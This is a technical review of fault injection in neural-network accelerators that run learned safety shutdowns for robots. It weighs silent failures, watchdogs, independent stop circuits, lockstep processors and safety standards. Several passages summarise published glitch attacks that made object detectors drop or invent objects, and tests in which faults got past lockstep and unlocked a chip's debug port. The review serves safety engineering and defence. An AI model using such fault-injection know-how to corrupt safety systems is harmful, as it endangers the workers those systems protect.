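Tonetto and colleagues reduced the time needed to simulate each fault. Their tool runs the network in ordinary software and sends one small block of multiplications to a circuit-level simulation of the accelerator's grid, where it injects the fault. With an 8-by-8 grid, simulating the complete chip for the first layer of ResNet50 took an hour and 16 minutes, while simulating only the grid took under six seconds. Across ten full networks and nearly 42 million faults, the mixed method was on average 6% slower than injecting faults purely in software.

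On average, 0.55% of the circuit-level faults changed the top label, against 2.98% of the software faults. The rates differ partly because the hardware masks some faults, for example when it multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. For a chip with 1,000 FIT of raw faults in its grid, the circuit-level rate gives 5.5 FIT and the software rate gives 29.8 FIT. Only the circuit-level result fits a 10 FIT budget, so the level at which faults are modelled could decide whether a design passes.

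Tyagi and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that software injection made networks look too robust. They estimated AlexNet's average loss of accuracy after a fault at 0.7% with software injection and 11.4% with their own method. Most of the gap comes from the registers that control the accelerator's sequence of work. Software tools leave these out, and a fault there usually crashes the accelerator, which counts as zero accuracy. Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the grid, so they also left out most of this control circuitry. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that the control registers never failed, they too found that software injection overstated the damage, though only slightly.

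For a learned shutdown with a watchdog, averaging crashes with wrong answers gives a safe stop the same weight as a missed person. A useful analysis would give crashes and wrong answers separate vulnerability factors. It would also cover the memory that holds the model, where faults can persist. Tonetto and colleagues did not simulate that memory. Tyagi and colleagues assumed that error correction protected it, but error correction did not protect the external memory in the proton-beam experiment.

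Simulation can also help designers without predicting a failure rate. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's layers between two accelerators so that faults reduce accuracy as little as possible. In one test, each of the four lowest bits in a 16-bit number had a 20% chance of flipping. The paper applies this fault model to both radiation and voltage glitches. Natural faults are far rarer than that, so the results can rank designs under severe stress but don't show how often any of them would fail in use.

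### Failures that come from the design

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits objects to measuring the safety of AI systems with methods built on random failure. Khlaaf argues that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design and keeps failing in the same circumstances until somebody changes it. Learned models share this problem, in Khlaaf's view, and their size and complexity make it worse. A person detector that cannot recognise crouching workers will miss them even on a perfect chip, and no vulnerability factor will reveal this.

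A rough calculation strengthens the objection. If a worker enters a cell four times an hour and the detector misses one approach in a thousand on a healthy chip, it will miss the worker about once every 250 hours, or 4 million FIT. Cutting the chip's silent failures from 100 FIT to 10 would make no noticeable difference to the worker's safety.

The chip running the model still fails randomly, however good or bad the model is. Texas Instruments says random hardware faults "cannot be eliminated", so engineers have to detect them and, where possible, prevent them. A persistent fault can also make the model miss every worker until someone reloads it, whereas a blind spot makes it miss only some. Khlaaf objects to applying hardware methods to the model, which leaves room for using them on the chip as one part of a wider risk assessment.

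Road vehicle standards make a similar division. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults, while a newer document meant to be used with it, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI models. Under this division, a flipped bit in the accelerator would be treated as a hardware fault, and the detector's trouble with crouching workers would be treated as a problem with the AI model.

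However, the two kinds of failure interact, as the results for the less accurate network in the study by Jonckers and colleagues suggest. In the robot cell, where the threshold is 0.65, a fault that lowers a raw score by 1 would turn a person's score of 0.95 into 0.87, and the arm would still stop. The same fault would turn 0.66 into 0.42, and the arm would keep moving. A chip fault is therefore most likely to cause a missed stop when the detector is already weak. A vulnerability factor averaged over clear, well-lit test images would understate that danger, so the test set should include many people whom the detector only just recognises.

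## The case for a shutdown that does not depend on the accelerator

Testing with workers whom the detector barely recognises gives a better estimate of how often a disturbed accelerator would miss someone. The functional-safety approach tries to make safety depend less on that rate. Engineers assume that the accelerator will eventually fail, perhaps in a way nobody foresaw, and add simple, safety-rated hardware that can cut the machine's power without relying on the accelerator.

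In the robot cell without a fence, the extra hardware could be a light curtain across the open side, connected to a safety controller and a pair of contactors. The network can still slow the arm when someone approaches. But if the accelerator returns the low scores of an empty cell while a worker walks in, the worker breaks a light beam and the contactors open. They open whether the low scores came from a corrupted weight, an old frame from the driver software or a worker who was crouching, so the engineers don't need to simulate billions of faults to find out which.

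### Letting either path stop the arm

The arrangement works only if each path can stop the arm by itself and neither can override the other. A faulty accelerator can then stop the arm unnecessarily, but it can't keep the other path from stopping the arm when needed.

Manufacturers have a reason to break this rule. A light curtain reacts to anything that crosses it, including a box of parts, and every needless stop interrupts production. A camera network can distinguish a box from a person, so manufacturers may be tempted to let the network switch the curtain off when only a box is coming through. The stop then depends on the accelerator again, and neither path protects a person whom the network mistakes for a box.

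Some networks also do jobs that no simple sensor can do. A light curtain could not replace the gate network of Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, because it cannot tell one person from another. Independent hardware could cut power to the machinery whenever anyone is beyond the gate, but that would defeat the purpose if the people the gate admits are supposed to work beside running machines.

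Where a simple device is enough, it is far more reliable than a person detector. Ding and colleagues cite a worked example from Siemens in which an emergency-stop button, a fail-safe controller and two contactors form a complete stopping chain. The dangerous failure rates below follow the methods of two machine-safety standards and are converted from failures per hour, the unit Ding and colleagues use, to FIT (failures per billion hours).

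| Part of the chain | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Fail-safe controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Whole chain | 7.35 | 12.4 |

A rate of 7.35 FIT means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, while the person detector in the earlier example misses somebody about every 250 hours. The precise figures are less reliable than the size of the gap, since the two standards differ by a factor of five on the same pair of contactors. The figures also apply to particular components, so a cell with a light curtain would need its own calculation.

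The controller accounts for more than two-thirds of the total under the ISO method. It is a computer, so a voltage glitch can disturb it too.

### Testing the chain as a whole

On this view, glitching only the accelerator is too narrow a test. The test should show whether the contactors open when a person-shaped target enters the cell, whatever state the accelerator is in. The tester should also disturb the other electronics in the chain, including the safety controller.

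Disturbing the accelerator is still useful because it tests whether the second path is really independent. The machine may contain a link between the two paths that the wiring diagram doesn't show. For example, the curtain's signal might pass through the same industrial computer that runs the accelerator's driver, so that a hung driver delays the stop. If the arm keeps moving after the light beam is broken while the accelerator is failing, the tester has found such a link.

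Each part of the chain also has checks of its own, and safety engineers rate these by their *diagnostic coverage*. This is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of those they miss. Neither rate includes harmless failures, such as a fault that stops the arm for no reason. In the Siemens example, coverage for the contactors is at least 99% because the controller switches them redundantly and monitors whether they respond.

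Suppose an accelerator has 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures. Hangs account for 900 FIT, and a watchdog catches them. Without it, the arm would keep following its last command. In the other 100 FIT, the accelerator returns low scores for a person in plain view, and no check detects the error. Coverage is 90%. If the manufacturer then eliminates 800 FIT of hangs by improving the firmware, coverage falls to 50%, although the worker is exposed to the same 100 FIT of silent failures. High coverage can result from good checks or from many easily detected crashes, so the undetected rate matters more to the worker.

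### One cause for two failures

A second shutdown path helps most if the two paths fail for unrelated reasons. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables both. Flooding, overheating and a shared design mistake can all do this, and so can a disturbance on a power supply that feeds both.

Even a small share of common causes makes a large difference. Take two paths that each suffer one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, with a full test every year. One path alone is broken 0.44% of the time on average, as in the earlier calculation. If the failures are independent, the average probability that both are broken is

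$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 0.000026$$

or about 170 times lower. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the failures hits both paths at once. They add

$$\frac{\beta \lambda T}{2} \approx 0.00044$$

when $\beta$ is 10%, the value that Ding and colleagues call conservative. The second path then makes the interlock less than ten times as reliable, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes.

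Engineers seldom measure this fraction on the finished machine. Under ISO 13849-1, they score the design against a checklist and need at least 65 points to pass. A glitch test cannot measure $\beta$ either, because it covers only one of the possible causes, but it can check whether a disturbance on the accelerator's supply affects the safety controller. If both draw on the same supply, a dip could make the network miss a worker just as the controller fails to react to the curtain.

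The contactors are less of a worry. A contactor that needs current to stay closed opens when its supply fails, so a voltage drop there tends to stop the machine. Circuits that monitor the supply voltage add further protection. According to Electronics Buzz (2025), in an article promoting one such product, supply monitors are mandatory at every safety integrity level. A glitch can be much shorter than the voltage sags and outages common in factories, so it would be worth testing whether the monitor reacts to it.

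### Two processors running in step

Safety controllers usually guard against a processor's mistakes with *lockstep*, in which two processors run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. *SafeLS* (2023) describes a version that Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues built at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Both processors receive the same inputs, but one gets them later, typically by two or three clock ticks. The circuit delays the earlier processor's results by the same number of ticks so that it can compare the two sets. One copy goes out to the rest of the chip if they match, and the circuit raises an alarm if they differ.

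With only two processors, the circuit cannot determine which result is right when they differ, so the surrounding system has to respond safely. In Sarraseca and colleagues' example of a car's brakes, software that runs every 50 milliseconds and must reach a decision within 200 can discard a suspect result and still decide in time. A robot's safety controller could do the same, or stop the arm.

The delay is meant to protect against common-cause failures. Two identical processors in the same state could respond to a dip in their shared supply with the same wrong result, which the comparison would miss. If one processor runs a few steps behind, it is doing something else when the dip occurs, so the errors should differ and the comparison should reveal them. Sarraseca and colleagues make the stronger claim that a fault affecting both processors cannot produce identical errors.

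Lockstep also protects only the parts that it duplicates. If an accelerator gives low scores to a worker in plain view, both lockstep processors receive those scores, apply the same threshold and agree that the cell is empty. The comparison finds no error because neither processor has made one. Running the network twice might catch the accelerator's error, but it would take more computing. Advertising a lockstep processor therefore shows very little about the accelerator beside it.

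### The 2017 tests

Before 2017, some people were optimistic that safety mechanisms like lockstep would also defeat deliberate glitches. NXP's 2016 slides, *Security vs Functional Safety*, argue that hardware behaves the same way whether a noise spike is accidental or malicious, so a chip designed for functional safety would detect either. The slides list lockstep among the ways to catch the resulting errors.

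Wiersma and Pareja tested this in 2017 on two modern microcontrollers with the highest automotive safety rating, ASIL D. They found that the mechanisms behind the rating did not adequately protect the chips against fault injection, and concluded that such chips need further countermeasures. The abstract of a SHA2017 conference talk, *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*, states more bluntly that lockstep "does not prevent fault injection". The speakers had also used injected faults to unlock the protected debugging port of an ASIL D chip. A later paper, *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems*, describes the tests as power glitching and reports that the lockstep mechanism did not detect when the processors skipped instructions.

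These results undermine any claim that a safety rating makes a chip glitch-proof, and they make the firm statement in *SafeLS* look too strong. They are weaker evidence against the rating itself, because ASIL D concerns accidental faults, while Wiersma and Pareja deliberately looked for disturbances that would get through. They spent about a week preparing each set-up, whereas disturbances in a factory's power supply are not chosen to defeat the chip. Unlocking a debugging port also does not show that a safety controller would have missed a stop.

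The glitch test should include the safety controller, because the controller's certificate does not establish how it responds to a disturbed supply. The controller should also have a separate power supply from the accelerator where possible, so that a single disturbance is less likely to reach both.

### Where the standards stand

ISO 26262 already recommends fault injection to check that hardware safety mechanisms work. It largely leaves the learned model and deliberate attacks on those mechanisms to other standards. Most of the relevant documents are under revision.

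The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still the published version. Voting on the hardware part of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to the catalogue entry from IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new hardware part adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, both of which matter for an independent shutdown. It sets requirements on malicious action only for the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest. A manufacturer may therefore have to consider sabotage without IEC 61508 specifying how well the chip must resist it.

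A companion part covers semiconductors at length for the first time. According to exida, a functional-safety certification company, it runs to more than 100 pages and includes tighter wording on using ordinary chips in safety systems and a new way to analyse redundancy within one chip. Many embedded accelerators are ordinary chips in this sense, so the restrictions could affect whether a manufacturer may rely on one for a shutdown.

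For road vehicles, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week vote on a draft of the new hardware part on October 14, so voting runs into January 2027. ISO's draft on supporting processes entered the same stage that day. That draft excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken, so a detector's trouble with crouching workers falls under ISO/PAS 8800 instead. ISO describes its existing volume on semiconductors as informative only, which means it offers interpretations but sets no requirements.

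General documents on AI and functional safety come closest to covering the robot cell. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes an AI model inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. A person detector that alone decides when to stop the arm is inside the safety function, while the light curtain and contactors are a conventional guard.

TR 5469 gives guidance, which its successor, TS 22440, is to turn into requirements. The German standards body DIN lists both arrangements in the scope of Part 1. BSI, its British counterpart, adds that the document includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC records show that Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

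A manufacturer could satisfy the hardware, AI and security standards separately and still not know whether a disturbed accelerator leaves the arm running.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Everything so far assumes that a machine without power is safe. Walking robots are the exception, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". A robot arm reaches its safe state by losing power and can stay there without any computing, but a walking robot's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires working sensors, motors and control software for as long as it stands.

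One test cell was built around a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with a light curtain on the open side and a fail-safe controller that sends the stop signal by radio. Everything up to the radio link uses certified components and can be assessed with established methods. After that, an ordinary onboard computer receives the signal and tells the balance software to halt. Neither the computer nor the software has a safety rating, and no dedicated standard covers humanoid robots in industry. This setup has no equivalent of the two contactors, which are straightforward to certify.

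Even a correct stop is difficult. If the robot brakes too hard, it can fall over. If the signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still. In the cell, the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1 second. The whole response takes about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, or nearly 1.3 if the radio link is as slow as its watchdog allows.

The delay determines how far away the light curtain must be. The standard formula is

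$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

where $K$ is the speed of an approaching person (1.6 metres per second for someone walking), $T$ is the response time and $C$ is an allowance for how far someone can reach through before the curtain reacts. With $T$ at 1.1 seconds, the first term alone comes to 1.76 metres, in a workspace that measures about 3 metres by 1.5. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which increases the distance further.

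Ding and colleagues cut the communication link to a walking robot in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. But the robot's own computer was working properly in those trials. A glitch that hangs that computer could make the robot fall and injure someone nearby, even if an alarm sounds at once, whereas a similar hang would only stop an arm.

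Drones face a similar problem because they also need working control to land safely. When Hsiao and colleagues simulated the loss of a drone's conventional fail-safe decisions, two of the three expected responses did not occur, but the drone still made its emergency landing.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

One response to the walking robot's problem is to use more machine learning. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether the robot could stop safely from its current position and movement. The shutdown is then itself learned, because the network is meant to trigger the stop if its confidence drops too low, before the robot reaches a state from which stopping would fail.

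To train the network, the researchers recorded the robot's movements as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. A simulator restarted the robot from many of the recorded moments and attempted a stop from each. A moment counted as safe if the simulated robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. Most moments were safe and added little to the training, so later rounds concentrated on those where the network's predictions were poor.

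On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but would have stopped the robot needlessly in 30.0% of the safe ones. These figures depend partly on the simulator, which labelled the recorded moments as safe or unsafe by simulating stops from them. In a separate test within the simulator, more friction between the robot's feet and the floor reduced accuracy on unsafe moments from 88.8% to 74.7%. A new floor could therefore make the monitor less accurate even if the chip has no fault.

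Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that the monitor can meet safety integrity level 2. At a very cautious setting, it identified 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation, and they treat a reliability above 99% as sufficient. The argument fails because the level 2 limit, which is below 1% for a function that a plant seldom needs, applies to the probability that the whole function fails, including its hardware. The 99.4% is only the network's accuracy on simulated examples while the computer works perfectly. The same setting also misclassified 38% of the safe moments.

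Three of the Siemens engineers who co-wrote that paper in March were more cautious in August, when they wrote with Ding and colleagues that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but provides no guarantee that an assessor could certify. The August position is better supported, and it matches how they treated another onboard safeguard, a laser-based obstacle stop, which they kept as an extra but left out of the safety argument.

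If the monitor runs on the same computer as the balance software, one voltage drop could disturb both. The monitor might then report that the robot can stop safely just as the software needed for the stop is failing. A separate computer and power supply would reduce that risk, but a safe stop would still depend on the balance software. Until engineers can show that the software will work, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and using physical measures to protect people if it falls.

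## Whether disturbed accelerators fail without an alarm

Separate power supplies and independent stop circuits are most valuable if a disturbed accelerator tends to fail silently. If it nearly always hangs, a watchdog can stop a robot arm at much lower cost. The best published counts come from the Neural Compute Stick 2, Intel's plug-in accelerator. In May 2026, Kučerák and colleagues reported 1,536 trials on one of these sticks, each using a single magnetic pulse. The pulse had a measurable effect in 800 trials. In 313 of those, the stick failed in a way that a watchdog would catch, and in the other 487 it returned wrong labels without an error message.

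The disturbance was electromagnetic, so these counts do not show how often a voltage glitch would have the same effect. The evidence on voltage glitches is more limited, consisting of two studies on microcontrollers (small general-purpose chips) and some tests, without published rates, on a commercial accelerator.

### One pulse per trial

The stick ran three networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 share a design, but ResNet-50 has more layers. VGG-11 has a simpler structure with large final layers. When no pulse was applied, ResNet-18 labelled 72.1% of 512 test images correctly, ResNet-50 78.1% and VGG-11 70.9%.

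The researchers began each trial by loading a network and classifying a reference image to confirm that it had loaded properly. They then delivered one pulse and measured the network's accuracy on the 512 images. In half the trials the pulse came while the stick was classifying images, and in the other half while it was idle.

A trial counted as *unchanged* if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, and as a *minor loss* if it changed by more than that, up to 50 points. In a *persistent collapse*, accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed down until someone reloaded the network. In a *device failure*, the stick hung, disconnected or returned an error, and needed its power switched off and on. Each row of the table covers 256 trials.

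| Network | State of the stick | Unchanged | Minor loss | Persistent collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Classifying | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | Classifying | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

"Minor" is a generous label, since it would include a fall in accuracy from 71% to 25%. Still, the ResNet networks nearly always kept their accuracy, lost almost all of it or stopped working. VGG-11 had many more partial losses. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its large final layers absorb some of the corruption, but they could not check this.

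The counts also roughly indicate how much a watchdog would help. If every harmful outcome were dangerous, a watchdog's diagnostic coverage would be device failures divided by harmful outcomes. For ResNet-50 during classification, that is 48 out of 134, or 36%. For VGG-11, it is 54% during classification but only 18% when idle, because the idle stick failed outright much less often. The researchers have no confirmed explanation for that difference. A manufacturer couldn't quote a single coverage figure for the chip, because coverage changes with the network and with what the chip is doing.

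The way the software sends images to the stick also affects how often it fails. In a separate test with ResNet-50, the researchers queued several images at once, as a live system might. Device failures during classification rose to about 48%, from about 25% when the stick received one image at a time. Hardly any trials counted as "unchanged", but that may be an artefact of using only 128 images per trial. In another comparison, the researchers found that such small sets could empty this category without any physical change in the device.

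### Wrong until someone reloads the network

After a persistent collapse, ResNet-50 labelled only 2% to 3% of the images correctly, and the other two networks labelled at most 5% correctly. Guessing among 1,000 labels would give 0.1%, so a little of the original network's function remained. The collapse affected every later image in the trial, yet the stick's software interface returned each result as a normal success.

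Reloading the network without switching the power off restored its accuracy every time. The pulse had therefore probably corrupted something the host computer had loaded onto the stick, rather than damaged the chip. The researchers could not tell whether the corruption was in the weights, the compiled instructions or settings such as scaling factors. Common fault models that flip bits only in a network's numbers would miss corruption in the instructions or settings.

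In the idle trials, the network passed its reference test before the pulse arrived and could still collapse before it classified the first image of the batch, so a check at loading time is not enough. A person detector that passes its self-test when the machine starts could be useless by the time a worker enters the cell.

Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses, all with ResNet-50. They found two patterns:

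- In 10 collapses, the scores stayed in their normal range, but the network used about 350 different labels instead of about 640. The commonest label went to 8% of the images, compared with 0.4% normally.
- In 12 collapses, scores hit the limits of the chip's number format, at plus or minus 1,023.5, and every image received the same label. The label varied from one collapse to another, although the pulse settings were the same.

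In the first pattern, the disturbed network agreed with a healthy copy on about 23% of the images. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 2% to 3%, because the healthy network is usually right, so agreeing with it that often should usually produce a higher accuracy. The recordings must have used a different set of images from the main trials, since 512 images cannot produce 640 labels, and this may explain part of the discrepancy. The second pattern is easier to interpret because the network's output no longer depended on the image.

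### How much depends on where the pulse lands

The rates in the table apply to one spot on the chip, which the researchers chose because pulses there often changed the accuracy and rarely hung the stick. The share of silent failures is therefore higher than it would be for pulses at random spots. Pulses near the centre of the chip mostly caused device failures.

The collapse rate depends heavily on the spot disturbed. When the researchers disturbed an idle stick at 2,750 random points, three pulses, or about 0.1%, caused a clear persistent collapse. At the chosen spot, the rate for an idle stick was between 18% and 29%, roughly 200 times as high. A yearly failure rate calculated from the 29% could therefore greatly overstate the danger from natural disturbances.

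A voltage glitch reaches everything on the same supply, so the tests with a larger coil, which disturbed much of the chip at once, may be a better guide than those aimed at a single spot. Strong pulses from that coil caused only device failures, but weaker ones could still cause persistent collapses. Severe and mild voltage drops might differ in the same way, but no published counts confirm this.

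All the results come from one stick, and a second could have different sensitive spots and different rates. The results were repeatable on the stick tested, where two sets of 64 trials on different days gave counts that differed by no more than one in any category. The researchers did not run an equally long series without pulses, which would have shown whether collapses sometimes happened for other reasons. Other causes seem unlikely to explain many of the collapses, because normal accuracy did not drift noticeably from day to day and the collapses were concentrated at particular spots.

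An earlier experiment on the same product produced a larger share of detectable failures. In 2025, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used bursts of magnetic pulses against a small network that reads handwritten digits. They repeated the faults they had found 100 times. Of the repetitions, 47% caused no successful fault, 32% caused a system error and 21% made the network give the wrong digit. System errors therefore made up 60% of the harmful outcomes, compared with 39% in the 2026 trials. The two studies used different networks and pulses, and chose the pulses differently, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but silent failures were common in both.

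Bhasin and colleagues also saw values inside the network jump to extremes. In one example, a few small negative numbers, such as −1.5, became values near 2,047. The network then gave one wrong digit a score of exactly 1 and every other digit 0. This resembles the collapses in which ResNet-50 gave every image the same label, although the 2025 study did not examine whether the errors persisted.

How a network stores its numbers can matter as much as its design when a fault occurs. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), Breier, Kučerák and Hou used magnetic pulses on a memory chip holding image classifiers. A single fault almost destroyed the accuracy of floating-point versions, while an 8-bit version of VGG-11 still labelled about 70% of images correctly.

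### Voltage glitches on microcontrollers

On a microcontroller, a neural network runs as ordinary program code. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested four networks that classify digits on such a chip. Voltage glitches reduced the accuracy of the simplest network from 97.74% to 12.51%. The other three fell from about 99% to between 9% and 11%, roughly the accuracy of guessing among ten digits.

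The glitches tended to make the network read every digit as 0, sometimes with complete confidence, so a high confidence score is no evidence that the hardware is working properly. In one example, the healthy network gave the correct digit, 1, a score of 0.99995, while the disturbed network gave 0 a score of 1.0.

The researchers had written the program, knew which step to disturb and aimed the glitch at it. A natural disturbance would be much less likely to hit that step, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The person detector of Badguna and colleagues instead converts each label's score separately, so the same error might not occur there. Voltage glitches also left the microcontroller unresponsive many times, more often than clock glitches did, and a watchdog could have detected those cases.

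A learned shutdown has to choose an action as well as recognise an image. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, glitched a microcontroller running learned control policies, which estimate the value of each available action and choose the highest. One policy used a small neural network to choose among four moves on a 16-square grid. In a broad search, 454 of 103,437 trials (0.44%) produced at least one wrong move. Narrower searches found wrong moves in about 2% to 3% of trials. The researchers treated these errors as temporary because the network's weights did not change.

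Another policy controlled a simulated traffic light, using a table of values instead of a neural network. It had only two actions, so its test was the closest of these experiments to a choice between running and stopping. The researchers applied 4,520 glitches in each of two traffic situations. None changed the chosen action, and 99% to 100% crashed the device. A wider search produced no wrong choice that the researchers could repeat reliably.

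They suggest that choosing between two actions takes only one comparison, and that a glitch strong enough to disturb it may disrupt the whole program instead of changing the choice. If so, a glitch on the processor that compares the person detector's score with 0.65 would be more likely to cause a crash than to reverse the decision. This is mildly reassuring about the decision rule, but it offers no reassurance that the scores being compared are correct.

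The traffic controller was much more vulnerable when a glitch corrupted its stored values. It kept learning while it ran, so it regularly rewrote its table. In three repeats, the researchers glitched these updates until one infinite value appeared in the table, then stopped glitching. The vehicles' accumulated waiting time rose 148-fold, from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and did not recover during the remaining simulated runs. The corruption spread to only about 4% of the table, and the device did not halt.

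In a related test, the researchers kept three copies of the table and applied 200 glitches while the controller was updating them. Of these, 72 corrupted stored data and 128 halted the device. A majority vote among the copies repaired all 72 errors. So voltage glitches, like magnetic pulses, can produce persistent errors as well as crashes. A detector with fixed weights never rewrites them during normal operation, so its weights cannot be corrupted this way. But it keeps weights and settings in memory for long periods, and Slooff and colleagues did not test whether a voltage glitch can corrupt stored values that the program is not rewriting.

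### Objects that disappear from an accelerator's output

The published work closest to a glitched safety shutdown comes from Keysight, which sells fault-injection equipment. *Glitching Edge AI*, by Van Woudenberg and Velegalati, describes voltage glitches on a commercial accelerator running an object detector. The detector missed some objects and reported others that were not in the image. The glitches could also change its confidence scores. The system kept running without detecting a fault.

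ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a conference on cryptographic hardware and software, reports thousands of trials on a commercial accelerator, with phantom objects and missing detections while the device continued to work normally. It appears to describe the same work as Keysight's webinar *Attacking AI with Fault Injection, Advancing FI with AI Assistance* (2026), though it mentions neither Keysight nor voltage. The webinar's listing says that Keysight's test set-up used YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object detector, and describes the results as preliminary.

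These tests combine a voltage glitch, a commercial accelerator and an object-detection network, which the other experiments studied separately. They are good evidence that a glitch can make a detector miss an object without crashing the device. Keysight has a commercial interest in the result, but the magnetic tests on Intel's stick make it believable.

The public descriptions don't give any rates, so a manufacturer cannot tell how often the glitches made objects disappear or how often they hung the accelerator instead. The glitches were also precisely timed, unlike natural disturbances.

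How long the errors last is just as important. The robot cell's three-second delay can cover a lapse of a frame or two, but not corruption that lasts until a reload. Keysight's public descriptions do not specify which happened.

### From a wrong output to a missed stop

None of these studies measured a stop decision, so any conclusion about a robot arm is an inference that depends on how the designer turns the network's output into a command. The table applies the outputs seen in the experiments to the design of Badguna and colleagues, in which the arm runs normally unless "person" is the top label with a score above 0.65.

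| Output from the accelerator | Related experiment | Likely effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" every time | The single-label collapses recorded by Kučerák and colleagues | It stays stopped, or slow if the false person is near the edge of the image |
| Some other label every time | The same collapses | It never stops for anyone |
| Low scores spread over several labels | Some of the wrong digits in the test by Bhasin and colleagues | It keeps running |
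| A worker missing from the detections | The tests by van Woudenberg and Velegalati | It keeps running, or restarts three seconds after the last detection |
| A phantom person | The phantom objects in the same tests | It stops or slows needlessly |
| No output | Device failures in several of the studies | It stops if a watchdog is fitted |

A detector stuck on a single label could therefore always stop the machine or never stop it. Never stopping it is more dangerous and seems much more likely. If a collapse were equally likely to settle on any of the detector's 80 labels, it would settle on "person" only once in 80 times. In the other 79 cases, the arm would not stop for any worker until someone reloaded the network.

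The equal odds are an assumption. Kučerák and colleagues report that the label varied across their 12 single-label collapses, but not how often each label appeared. Their networks also gave one label to a whole image, while a detector produces thousands of candidates. Corruption might leave some of the candidates that show the worker intact.

The effect of a partial collapse on a worker's safety is harder to estimate. Suppose a damaged detector recognised a worker in 23% of frames, the share of images on which ResNet-50 still agreed with its undamaged copy. At ten frames a second, if each frame were an independent chance, detection would take about 0.4 seconds on average, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.7 metres in that time. At 3% of frames, closer to the accuracy in the main trials, the averages would be 3.3 seconds and 5.3 metres. Real frames are not independent,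 because consecutive images of the same worker look alike, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next.

Invalid numbers could also cause a silent failure. When Slooff and colleagues glitched their neural network during training, all 340 of its weights became "not a number" in the worst cases. Computers use this special value for undefined results, and any test of whether it is greater or less than another number comes out false. If a person's score became "not a number", the test for a score above 0.65 would come out false and the arm would keep running. A rule that let the arm run only while every person score was below 0.65 would stop it. An accelerator that uses only 8-bit integers has no such value, but an error there could still produce a wrong score that is a valid number.

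### What happens under natural faults

Silent failures also occurred in particle-beam tests, where nobody aims the disturbance. In the longer silent episode of the proton-beam experiment, the accelerator answered "bird" 39 times, which resembles the single-label collapses on Intel's stick. Memon and colleagues could rule out some simple explanations. The accelerator was not reusing an old image, because none of the images showed a bird. It was also not repeating its last correct answer, which was "dog", and blank scores would have produced a different label. The accelerator had answered correctly before the episode, so the error began during operation, not at loading.

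In both silent episodes in that experiment, the next attempt to run the classifier, about a minute later, failed. The same fault may have caused both the wrong answers and the later failure, but the records are not enough to confirm this. A watchdog would eventually have stopped a robot arm in such a case, but a worker could have walked into the cell before it did.

Object detectors can also tolerate some faults. Badat (2025), in *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, exposed the chip used in the Neural Compute Stick 2 to a proton beam while it ran a small object detector. There were many errors, but post-processing filtered out many of the false predictions they caused. For a robot arm, this would reduce needless stops. It would not help if the network missed a worker, because filtering cannot restore a detection that the network never produced.

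NASA (2024) tested another accelerator, the SAKURA-I, with protons and found errors in a YOLOv5 detector's confidence scores, although the detector still identified the objects correctly. NASA classed these errors as tolerable, but in a safety shutdown they would be tolerable only if the confidence score for a worker stayed above the threshold.

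## Whether the fault models match how neural networks run

Physical results exist for only a few accelerators, so engineers start from a fault model to predict how another chip would behave. Two models are common. Security researchers often assume that a glitch makes a processor skip one instruction, while reliability engineers usually assume that a disturbance flips one bit. Slooff and colleagues note that voltage glitches can cause both skipped instructions and corrupted data.

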